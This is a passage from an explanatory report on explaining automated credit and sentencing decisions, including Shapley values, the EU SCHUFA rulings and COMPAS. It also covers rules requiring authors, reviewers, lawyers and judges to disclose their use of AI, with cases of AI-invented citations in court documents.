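### Calculating reasons from a machine-learning model

In a scorecard, high credit utilisation lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the application. In a machine-learning model, it may lower the score much more for a person with a short credit history than for someone with a long one. The lender then can't read each factor's effect from a table, and has to choose a way to divide the joint effect between the factors.

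A common solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. In a credit model, a factor's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score. The calculation starts from the average score of a comparison group, replaces the group's values with the applicant's one factor at a time, and measures the change in score at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the factors and averages each factor's changes.

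Suppose a model uses only utilisation and length of history, and the comparison group's average score is 160. Giving everyone in the group the applicant's utilisation lowers the average to 140, giving them the applicant's history instead lowers it to 150, and giving them both lowers it to 110. If utilisation is changed first, it lowers the average by 20 points and history then lowers it by 30. If history is changed first, it lowers the average by 10 points and utilisation then lowers it by 40. Averaged over the two orders, utilisation lowers the score by 30 points and history by 20. These add up to the 50-point gap between the applicant and the group. Utilisation has the larger effect, so it would be the first reason in the letter.

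Two factors can be ordered in only two ways, but 20 can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion, so software has to estimate the values or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

On an ordinary scorecard, the order in which factors are added makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average. The CFPB's two comparisons are therefore Shapley calculations with different comparison groups. As in the scorecard example, two lenders using the same machine-learning model and software may give different reasons if one compares refused applicants with people who just pass and the other compares them with everybody.

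Lenders also have to choose how to handle related factors. Income and credit limits tend to rise together, so replacing one without the other can produce an unrealistic applicant with a very low income and very high credit limits. Some versions of the method avoid this by keeping related factors consistent, but they can then assign an effect to a factor the model doesn't use, because it is related to one the model does. That would fit poorly with Regulation B, which allows reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored.

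LIME, which doesn't use Shapley values, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant and takes the reasons from the simple model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods and found that they often differed on which factors mattered most and in what order. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, who had no principled way of settling such differences and often used whichever method they knew or preferred. A factor that dominates a decision, as utilisation does in the scorecard example, will probably appear under most methods, so the choice of method matters more for the second, third and fourth reasons in a letter.

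A large model may also draw on so many factors that four reasons explain little of a refusal. If an applicant is 50 points short and the four largest factors account for 12 of those points, a letter listing them can be accurate but leave out about three-quarters of the explanation. Lenders can group related factors, for example by treating six measures of card debt as one reason, but the grouping then affects which reasons rank highest.

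### Reasons an applicant cannot act on

The CFPB's 2022 circular says applicants might use the reasons to correct a mistake or improve their credit. Even a bare list of factors can be enough to correct a mistake, because a person who has never missed a payment and reads "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong. It is harder to use such a list to improve one's credit.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a lower card balance. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue that both counterfactual explanations and statements of the principal reasons for a decision assume too much about the link between a factor in a model and something a person can do. For instance, an applicant who changes jobs to raise their income might lose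 points for length of employment.

A lender also has trouble telling which change would be easiest for an applicant. It can calculate that an extra $5,000 of income raises the score as much as another year at the same address, but it doesn't know which the applicant could manage. Barocas and colleagues point out that a change that helps with a loan may harm another part of the applicant's life, and that the lender may have replaced its model by the time the applicant reapplies.

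A lender could choose more useful reasons if it knew more about each applicant's circumstances, but it would have to collect more personal data. Choosing the reasons also gives the lender some power over what applicants do. For example, it could favour reasons that lead people towards products it sells.

US law limits that power by putting accuracy ahead of usefulness. If length of credit history was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender can't leave it out of the letter just because the applicant can do nothing about it. This seems right, because a reason can be worth knowing even if the applicant can't change it. A nurse refused a car loan because of their profession can't sensibly change careers to get one, but can complain, apply to another lender or ask a regulator whether the factor is lawful.

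### The right to an explanation in the EU

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have largely settled how these rules apply to credit.

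The first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), came on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants might get no explanation from either company, because the lender might not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to tell them.

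As with New York's hiring law, much therefore depends on how heavily the decision-maker relies on a score. But *SCHUFA* covers the company that produces the score, whereas ECOA requires the lender to give the principal reasons.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on February 27, 2025, the court decided what the explanation must contain. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment had found her credit inadequate. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, to explain it. The court ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation would not be enough.

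The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and tells the customer much more than a US letter that gives only "length of residence" as the reason. The court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

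US applicants, though, get their reasons, or at least an offer of them, within 30 days, whereas people in the EU must first make a request under the GDPR. The Austrian customer litigated for years over her ten-euro contract.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive brings the two approaches closer together. Member states have had to apply it since November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant without undue delay and must say whether it used automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, which US lenders don't have to disclose. If it did, the applicant can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and have a person review the decision.

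Some researchers doubt that any of this will produce useful explanations. The blog SmarterArticles summarises several papers from 2026, including one by a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It also reports that three researchers in Germany have shown mathematically that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to determine whether a decision about them was wrong. Shapley values, for example, can explain a wrong score as well as a correct one. An applicant can still find an error by recognising a false entry among the reasons. The limit is more serious for someone whose data are all correct but whose score is wrong.

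The applicant from the scorecard example would probably get a fuller explanation in the EU under the directive. A US lender could list "credit utilisation" and "recent inquiries" without saying how far the applicant fell short. A European lender would have to disclose the automated assessment and, on request, explain its logic. If it followed the court's suggestion, it could add that raising the applicant's utilisation score to the average of those who just pass would have brought the total only to 135, so paying down the cards that far would not have been enough.

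## Signed declarations by reviewers, authors and lawyers

Reviewers, authors and lawyers sign statements about their own conduct for a journal, funder or court that can punish them, whereas employers and lenders describe their tools to the people they judge. A signer may declare that they used AI, promise not to use it, or certify that they checked the content, whatever tools they used.

A declaration of AI use helps the recipient decide what to check. If a lawyer states that AI wrote paragraphs 20 to 30 of a brief, a law clerk can check the citations in those paragraphs first. But the clerk can't confirm from the brief that AI wrote only those paragraphs. If there is no declaration, the clerk can't tell whether the lawyer avoided AI or used it without saying so.

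A promise not to use AI is just as hard to check. It gives the journal a record that the reviewer knew and accepted the rule, which makes it easier to punish someone who leaves a chatbot's opening line in the text. It is not evidence of a good review, since a reviewer who keeps the promise can still misread the paper.

The recipient of a certificate of accuracy can check it against the document. If a lawyer certifies that every case in a brief exists, the opposing lawyer can look the cases up without knowing how anyone found them. This works only for claims that someone can look up, which excludes opinions such as a reviewer's view that a finding is unimportant.

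### What authors declare

Many medical journals take their rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors of general medical journals. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, under which authors, reviewers and editors who use AI "should disclose which tool was used, and for what purpose". It is hard to say how many journals follow this, because in May 2025 ICMJE stopped listing the journals that claim to follow its recommendations.

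The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has asked both authors and reviewers about AI since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues). *AI in Scholarly Publishing* (2024), by Flanagin, one of the network's senior editors, shows the wording of the form for authors. Those who had used AI had to describe the AI-generated content, name the tool, version and manufacturer, and confirm, in something close to a certificate, that they took responsibility for the content's integrity. They also had to repeat the description in the paper, along with the dates of use.

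Basic tools for checking grammar and spelling were exempt. But in one published example that Flanagin showed, authors had used ChatGPT to make their English more fluent, and about half of the declarations that Perlis and colleagues studied concerned language and editing. Whether authors had to declare a correction apparently depended on which program made it. The JAMA Network revised its policy in August 2026 and now publishes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The revised policy may settle some of these cases.

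The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal now require an AI statement in every paper they publish. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the editorial that explains the policy, says that authors should face no "penalty" for using AI. The editors also declare their own use in it: one of them had run Google searches, which show AI summaries above the results. If authors applied the same standard, nearly every paper would declare AI use, and readers would learn little from the declaration.

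For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form. It also held them responsible for whatever the LLM produced, even if the LLM had done all the research. The organisers based both rules on the conference's existing code of ethics, so they could apply its penalties, including desk rejection. When people complained in November 2025 about LLM-generated papers, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers that made "extensive" use of LLMs without disclosing it. Authors who didn't disclose minor use, such as polishing a few sentences, would also have broken the rule and risked the same penalty.

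ICLR has written a more detailed declaration for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose using AI to propose hypotheses, help with proofs, translate or interpret results. It only recommends disclosing that AI drafted parts of the paper or wrote code. These priorities make sense if the aim is to find out where the ideas came from, but they will surprise people who think disclosure is mainly about AI-written text.

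The conference's model statement also has authors list the tasks for which they did not use AI, which makes the disclosure less ambiguous. If a free-form acknowledgement doesn't mention AI, the author may have forgotten or misunderstood the rule, but a statement that AI had no part in the proofs is either true or false. The conference doesn't require this format.

A structured form can also help willing authors disclose more. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) built a form that has step-by-step questions about authors' AI use and generates a disclosure statement. They had 31 academics write statements with and without it. The statements written with the form were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness, and the academics felt no less comfortable with them. A more complete statement may not be more truthful,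 however, and people who volunteer for a study of disclosure may be unusually willing to disclose.

### What reviewers declare or promise

Rules for reviewers are stricter. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, to keep the manuscript confidential, and to disclose any use. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Peer Review Among Top 100 Medical Journals* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) checked the journals' websites in the summer of 2024 and found that 46 of the 100 prohibited AI in peer review, 32 permitted limited use and 22 gave no guidance. Among publishers, Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited AI in peer review, while Wiley and Springer Nature preferred limited use.

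Most of the 32 journals that permitted AI use still barred reviewers from uploading manuscript content to AI tools. Li and colleagues found this restriction at 71 of the 78 journals with guidance, so even if all 46 journals that banned AI use were among the 71, at least 25 of the permissive journals must have been too. A reviewer for one of these journals could ask an LLM to polish a sentence or explain a statistical test, but could not show it the paper. Twenty-five journals permitted restricted use only if reviewers disclosed it in their reports.

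Only 17 journals linked to ICMJE's recommendations or to similar ones from the World Association of Medical Editors, and five journals' guidance contradicted them. The figures are more than two years old, and for some journals the researchers had to use the publisher's general guidance.

Research funders have mostly chosen bans for the researchers who review grant applications. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, requires reviewers to sign an agreement that they will not upload applications, or original ideas from them, to online generative AI tools, according to *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*. The European Research Council's guidelines, announced in March (ERC, 2026), forbid reviewers to use AI to summarise proposals, assess their merit or draft evaluations. In Britain, UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation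 and assessment* lets assessors use AI only to refine their language, without entering any part of the application. Seven British research organisations, including UKRI, repeated the ban on entering applications when they revised Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* (2023) in June 2026.

Applicants usually have more freedom than reviewers. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* bars reviewers from uploading proposals to tools the agency hasn't approved, but only encourages applicants to say how they used AI. UKRI tells its assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI, which protects applicants from suspicion and from the consequences of a wrong guess.

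### Confidentiality, and why bans discourage honest answers

The main reason for restricting reviewers is confidentiality, which 75 of the 78 journals with guidance cited. Authors send a journal unpublished results on the understanding that only the editors and reviewers will see them. A reviewer who pastes the manuscript into a public chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or train a model on it. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Zero Risk Is Impossible* that a reviewer can ask the company to delete the text but can't confirm that it did. Matsubara would also stop reviewers from uploading their own reviews, which can reveal the paper's contents.

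Confidentiality is a weaker reason for banning a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer. The JCI's editors ban these models too, partly because the manuscript might influence the model's later answers when the reviewer uses it for their own research. That seems unlikely if the model keeps no record of earlier sessions, since using it doesn't change it. Jackson and colleagues' other reasons are better. They say a journal can't verify which type of model a reviewer used. They also want the reviewer's own opinion, and could run an AI tool themselves if they wanted its output. This last reason would justify a ban even if every tool were perfectly private.

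Suppose a journal bans AI, and a reviewer writes a careful report and then has ChatGPT tidy three paragraphs. If the review form asks about AI use, the reviewer can either admit to breaking the rule or give a false answer that the editor will probably never discover. The question will mostly catch honest people, and the editor may take a long run of "no" answers as evidence that the ban is working. Perlis and colleagues suggest that the JAMA Network's guidance against using AI may explain why very few of its reviewers declared any use.

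Rules that permit AI use have a milder version of the same problem. *ESR Journals editors' joint statement on Guidelines*, from a group of radiology journals, asks reviewers who used an AI tool without breaching the manuscript's confidentiality to name the tool. Those reviewers can easily comply, but editors have more reason to worry about reviewers who did breach confidentiality. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose LLM use, but those whose use had breached confidentiality risked having all their own papers rejected.

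For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the LLM, as well as a declaration. Authors don't see this material, but the senior organisers can compare it with the finished review to judge whether the LLM changed the wording or supplied the opinion, which a declaration alone can't show. They treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation.

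This means more work for honest reviewers, because those who hide their LLM use can skip the extra text box. The organisers seem happy to discourage LLM use, and suggest that reviewers consider submitting the unpolished original instead. By contrast, ICML's *LLM Policy* allows reviewers who have chosen the more permissive of that conference's two policies to upload papers to tools that meet its privacy conditions. Those reviewers can use AI without having anything to hide.

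### Canada's Federal Court and its co-author test

Canada's Federal Court reviews decisions by federal bodies, many of them about immigration. In December 2023 it began requiring lawyers and parties to declare AI-generated content in documents they prepare for litigation, and updated the requirement in May 2024. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (Federal Court, 2024) requires the declaration to appear in the document's first paragraph. The court's sample declaration states that AI "was used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". The 2023 version did not require paragraph numbers, which make the declaration much more useful to anyone checking the document.

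A party must make the declaration if AI directly provided some of the content. If AI only criticised a draft or suggested changes, and a person considered them and made the changes by hand, the party doesn't need to make one. The court sums this up by asking whether AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". The requirement doesn't cover expert reports, because the court expects experts to mention AI when they describe their methods.

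The court received so few declarations that it posted videos explaining the rule, according to *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024). In one, Justice Alan Diner offers a simpler test, which is whether AI is doing something that lawyers would once have done themselves or given to an associate or a student. Under this test, a lawyer who asks AI for the leading cases on a point must declare it, even after confirming that every case is real. So must a lawyer who has AI assess the other side's argument and pastes parts of the answer into a brief, or who has it translate a decision into French. Lawyers don't have to declare using a grammar checker.

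Diner's test doesn't quite match the written rule, though it is easy to remember. Law firms have long asked students to proofread briefs and suggest improvements, and the court exempts both tasks when AI does them. A list of leading cases is arguably a recommendation, which the written rule also exempts, but Diner would have the lawyer declare it. Two conscientious lawyers could do the same research with the same tool and disagree about whether to declare it.

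The court also expects lawyers who take over a case to make their best efforts to find out whether AI wrote any of the earlier documents. If they can't find out but suspect it did, Diner would like them to declare the suspicion.

### The Canadian Bar Association's objections

The Canadian Bar Association (CBA) objected to a draft of the rule in November 2023. Law360 (2024) reports that the CBA was concerned about privilege, prejudice and duplication, and thought the draft defined AI too broadly. The chief justice's office replied that the draft was outdated and that the final version reflected consultation and two years of committee work. The reply didn't address each objection, but the text of the rule and the court's later explanations do, with mixed success.

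Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and work that lawyers do to prepare for litigation. A lawyer who had to explain how they used AI might reveal, for example, that they had asked it about weaknesses in their own client's case. Canada's Federal Court largely avoids this problem by asking only which content AI generated. The objection is stronger against Manitoba's Court of King's Bench, which requires parties to indicate how they used AI, and the Yukon Supreme Court, which asks for the tool and its purpose.

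The CBA also feared that judges would treat a party's documents differently after a declaration. In its 2024 update, the court promised that a declaration "in and of itself, will not attract an adverse inference". But Diner says that declarations let law clerks and opposing lawyers check the documents, so extra scrutiny is part of their purpose. The court could still read a party's brief more suspiciously than others without thinking worse of the party for using AI, and its promise doesn't cover opposing lawyers.

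The objection about duplication was that lawyers already have professional duties of honesty, so they shouldn't have to certify that they had checked AI-assisted text. The court answers that people who represent themselves don't have those duties, and that imposing special AI rules on them alone would be unfair. That is a good reason to apply one rule to everybody, but it doesn't explain why the rule should be about AI. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, a criticism of the original notice, technology lawyer Sookman (2023) sees no convincing reason for a declaration when a person has properly verified the content, and warns that the requirement could discourage lawyers from using tools that make legal services cheaper.

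### Certifying accuracy instead

Since December 2024, Ontario's civil courts have required a party that files a factum, the written argument in a case, to include a signed statement certifying that the signer is satisfied that every authority listed in the factum is authentic. The rule doesn't mention AI, and it applies to everyone who files a factum, including people without a lawyer and lawyers who have never used a chatbot.

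This certificate avoids most of the CBA's objections. It doesn't reveal how a lawyer prepared the case, and it can't prejudice the court against AI users because it doesn't identify them. Nobody has to decide whether a search engine with AI summaries counts as AI. It also covers mistakes that people make without AI, such as copying a wrong citation from an old brief. It may still duplicate existing duties, but it at least reminds the signer to look up the cases before filing.

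However, the certificate covers only whether the authorities are authentic. If an LLM cites a real case but misstates what the judge decided, every authority in the factum is authentic and the argument is still wrong. Because everyone signs the certificate, office staff may also come to paste it into every document as a matter of routine. And unlike with the Federal Court's declaration, a clerk can't use it to identify which paragraphs to check first.

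Some US federal judges began issuing standing orders on AI use in mid-2023, after two New York lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. A standing order applies to every case before the judge who issues it, and the requirements varied by judge. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers who had used AI to disclose it and to certify that every citation was accurate. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio banned the use of AI in preparing filings.

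Starr's and Baylson's orders also show a drawback of tying a certificate to AI. Neither order required a lawyer who used no AI to certify that the citations were accurate. Ontario's certificate, by contrast, covers every authority in the factum, however the lawyer found it.

In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's. After receiving comments, it decided in June 2024 against a special rule. It reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the truth of their filings and warned that using AI would be no excuse. This is essentially the CBA's argument about duplication, and US lawyers' signatures do already carry that responsibility. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rule-makers published a draft evidence rule, Rule 707, for comment. It would apply the reliability test for expert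 testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, but would not require lawyers to declare that AI had drafted a brief.

Journals could partly copy Ontario by having reviewers certify that every reference in a review exists. ICLR already punishes false claims and invented references, whether or not an LLM produced them. But such a certificate would not stop a reviewer from uploading a confidential manuscript to an LLM, or show that the opinion in the review was the reviewer's own. For that, a journal still needs a promise from the reviewer or some record of how they worked.

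The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed a similar division in February 2026. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in written arguments if a named lawyer took professional responsibility for the document. Experts would have to explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks. For witness statements prepared for trial, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to generate or rephrase the evidence. Anyone can check a legal argument against the cases it cites, but courts want a witness's own recollection and have no database that would show whether an LLM made it sound more certain.

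## What judges must say about their own use of AI

Canada's Federal Court requires lawyers to declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph of a brief, but it does not require a similar declaration from its judges. Many other courts also require more disclosure from the people who appear before them than from their judges. Their rules for judges mostly concern accuracy and confidentiality, and usually let judges decide whether to disclose their own AI use to the parties.

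### How US federal judges use AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who answered, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research service in Westlaw, a legal database (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

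Judges mainly used AI for legal research (30%) and for reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% to edit them. Some said they used AI to "inform decisions" (4.5%) or "make decisions" (1.8%). Since 110 judges answered the question, 1.8% is only two judges. The same share of all 1,738 judges in the study population would be about 30, but because that estimate is based on two judges, the true number could easily be a handful or more than a hundred.

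The answers also depended on the wording. About half the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who used one weekly. Some of these judges would probably also leave AI out of a disclosure statement, without meaning to mislead anyone.

The response rate of 22% is a bigger problem. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that judges who answered differ from those who didn't. The true figure for the whole sample could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of the 390 judges who didn't answer had ever used AI at work, to 91%, if all of them had. Both extremes are implausible, but even the direction of the bias is unclear. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer, while some users may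 have stayed quiet because two judges had recently embarrassed themselves with AI. Only six appeals judges replied. The figures are also a year old, and by March judges were exploring AI for jury instructions and procedural histories, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

The survey also asked about AI policies in chambers, meaning a judge's own office and staff. A third of judges permitted or encouraged AI use, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories don't fully describe the judges' rules. One judge who encouraged AI use had a firm rule against letting it generate the content of orders, while another who formally prohibited it let clerks use it for research on Westlaw.

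Jaitley and colleagues did not ask whether judges told the parties about AI use. One judge commented that staff could use AI "with disclosure and permission", which presumably meant disclosure to the judge. At least two others did not know whether their staff used it. A duty to tell the parties would achieve little in those chambers unless clerks first had to tell the judge.

### Two orders withdrawn in 2025

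On June 30, 2025, Judge Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against CorMedix. Three weeks later a defence lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. According to Grassley's (2025) letter to Neals, the opinion attributed two invented quotations to the defendants, quoted earlier decisions that did not contain the quoted words, and described cases as having been allowed to proceed when courts had dismissed them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that Lichtman was not asking Neals to reconsider the ruling. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after Lichtman wrote, and in August issued a new one that reached the same result.

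Neals (2025) told the Administrative Office that a law school intern had researched the case with ChatGPT, without permission and without telling anyone, and that an early draft had gone out by mistake. The judge's ban on generative AI, previously verbal, is now in writing.

The August opinion did mention the withdrawn one, in a footnote that Neals quoted after Grassley complained that there was no mention. But in that footnote the court said only that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Someone who read both opinions would learn that the court had made a mistake, but not that ChatGPT was involved.

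The Mississippi order, which Judge Wingate's clerk had drafted with Perplexity, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, misattributed four phrases to the law, and cited declarations from four people who "may not even exist". A corrected version with the original date replaced it, and Wingate refused to put the first order back on the docket.

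Wingate later told the Administrative Office that leaving a flawed draft on the record might have led people to cite it. The court had called the mistakes "clerical", which was supposed to mean that someone had failed to check information, not that the legal reasoning was wrong.

The corrected order also cited a nonexistent decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, but it stayed in the order. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Mississippi, threw out the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had since issued and ordered the case moved to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". The state can therefore enforce the law again while the case continues, as Arrington (2026) notes in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

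This casts some doubt on the view that disclosing AI use would have added little. If Wingate had admitted in July 2025 that a clerk had used Perplexity, the state's lawyers would have had good reason to look up every citation in the replacement order. That might not have fixed the order, though, since publicity about the invented case did not.

Wingate's admission also worked against him, because the appeals court relied on his letter for its account of how the errors arose. The court imposed no sanction, though, whereas lawyers who file invented citations risk fines and referral to the bar. That difference supports Grassley's complaint about a double standard, but only on punishment. Both judges wrote that they had no rules on litigants' use of AI, so neither had required lawyers to make a disclosure that he was unwilling to make himself.

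### Which courts must tell the parties

Of the six court systems below, only Colombia's clearly expects judges to tell the parties in each case.

| Court system | What the rules ask of judges | Must judges tell the parties? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom | No |
| California | Consider disclosing AI-created content given to the public | No |
| Canada's Federal Court | No AI in judgments without public consultation | No, but the court announces its uses |
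| England and Wales | Take responsibility for anything issued in their name | No |
| Colombia | Make clear how and where they used AI | Yes |
| Brazil | Mention AI help with drafting if they wish; the court logs it | No |

The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance on July 31, 2025, after Wingate's order but before it was explained. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends checking everything it produces. It recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, so a judge can follow the guidance without disclosing anything.

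The judiciary has not published this guidance, and the public knows its contents mainly from the Administrative Office's letter to Grassley. In September, Judge Sidney Thomas, who heads the judiciary's AI task force, said more guidance might follow within a year, according to *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian retelling of a Reuters story.

California treats judging separately from other court work. The state's Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2025) proposed a binding rule and an advisory standard, and the state adopted both. Under the rule, courts that allow generative AI must have a policy that requires disclosure when a work given to the public consists entirely of AI output. But the rule covers judges only in tasks outside their role as decision-makers, a limit that also appears in the Task Force's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025).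 Under the advisory standard, judges deciding cases should consider disclosure but don't have to disclose. A clerk who publishes a leaflet written entirely by AI could therefore have a firmer duty to disclose than a judge who uses AI on a ruling.

The California rule does not bind litigants, but the law firm Morgan Lewis advises lawyers to consider disclosing their AI use anyway, because judges may come to expect it (*California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use*, 2025).

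Other US courts have focused on who makes the decision. The District of Columbia's policy forbids users to delegate decisions to any AI tool, according to D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. New York's interim policy covers judges and staff, including official work they do on personal devices, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*.

Canada's Federal Court made its pledge in late 2023 and repeated it in September 2025. The pledge covers the court's reasons as well as its conclusions. The court does use AI to help its translators, as it announced in a public notice. It has also tested AI on bench memos, the summaries that clerks write to prepare judges for a case. Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, reports that judges compared memos by AI and by clerks without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI's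 in almost a quarter of cases.

If clerks start using such memos, the court will have to decide whether they fall under the pledge. A memo can determine which arguments the judge notices, even though it does not decide the case. Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, was already wary of a judge who wrote a 30-page draft and had AI cut it to 15, because the tool might change the substance.

Quebec's courts seem more permissive about editing. They adopted joint guidelines this year after *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision had cited invented cases. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges may use AI to revise or rephrase text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft their reasons.

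In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales promised in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI will support judges' decisions but not replace them. Its detailed guidance is still the version announced in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Under that guidance, judges are personally responsible for what they issue but do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. If a litigant without a lawyer appears to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask what the litigant did to check its answers.

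Colombia's rule came from a case about whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. In January 2023, the judge hearing the case in Cartagena asked ChatGPT several legal questions and printed its answers in the ruling. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of the parties' rights, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. The court could examine that question partly because the judge had published the exchange.

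The Constitutional Court then set out criteria for other judges. Under its transparency criterion, judges must make clear what they used AI for and where the results appear, so that the parties can understand the use and contest it. The Court also ordered the body that administers Colombia's courts to write guidelines, which followed that December.

Under Resolution 615 of 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges use generative AI to help draft rulings, provided that they review the text and remain responsible for it. Judges can decide whether to mention this help in the ruling, but the court's computer system must log it automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. An auditor could therefore find out whether judges who use AI have more of their rulings overturned, but the losing party in a particular case might never learn that AI had helped write the ruling.

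### Secret risk scores and State v. Loomis

Some US judges were using software in sentencing well before today's chatbots existed. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from interview answers and criminal records. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk, which the judge mentioned when sentencing him to six years in prison.

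In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS scores because the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he had seen the scores and could check the answers and public records used to produce them. But checking that this information is correct does not show whether the formula weights it sensibly. A US lender must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, but Loomis had no comparable right to know which answers had raised his scores most.

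The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges may still use the scores to help decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision outside prison. The difference between these uses seems small, because an offender who fails that test will often go to prison.

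The court also required any presentence report with COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, and has used this to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores
- the scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk
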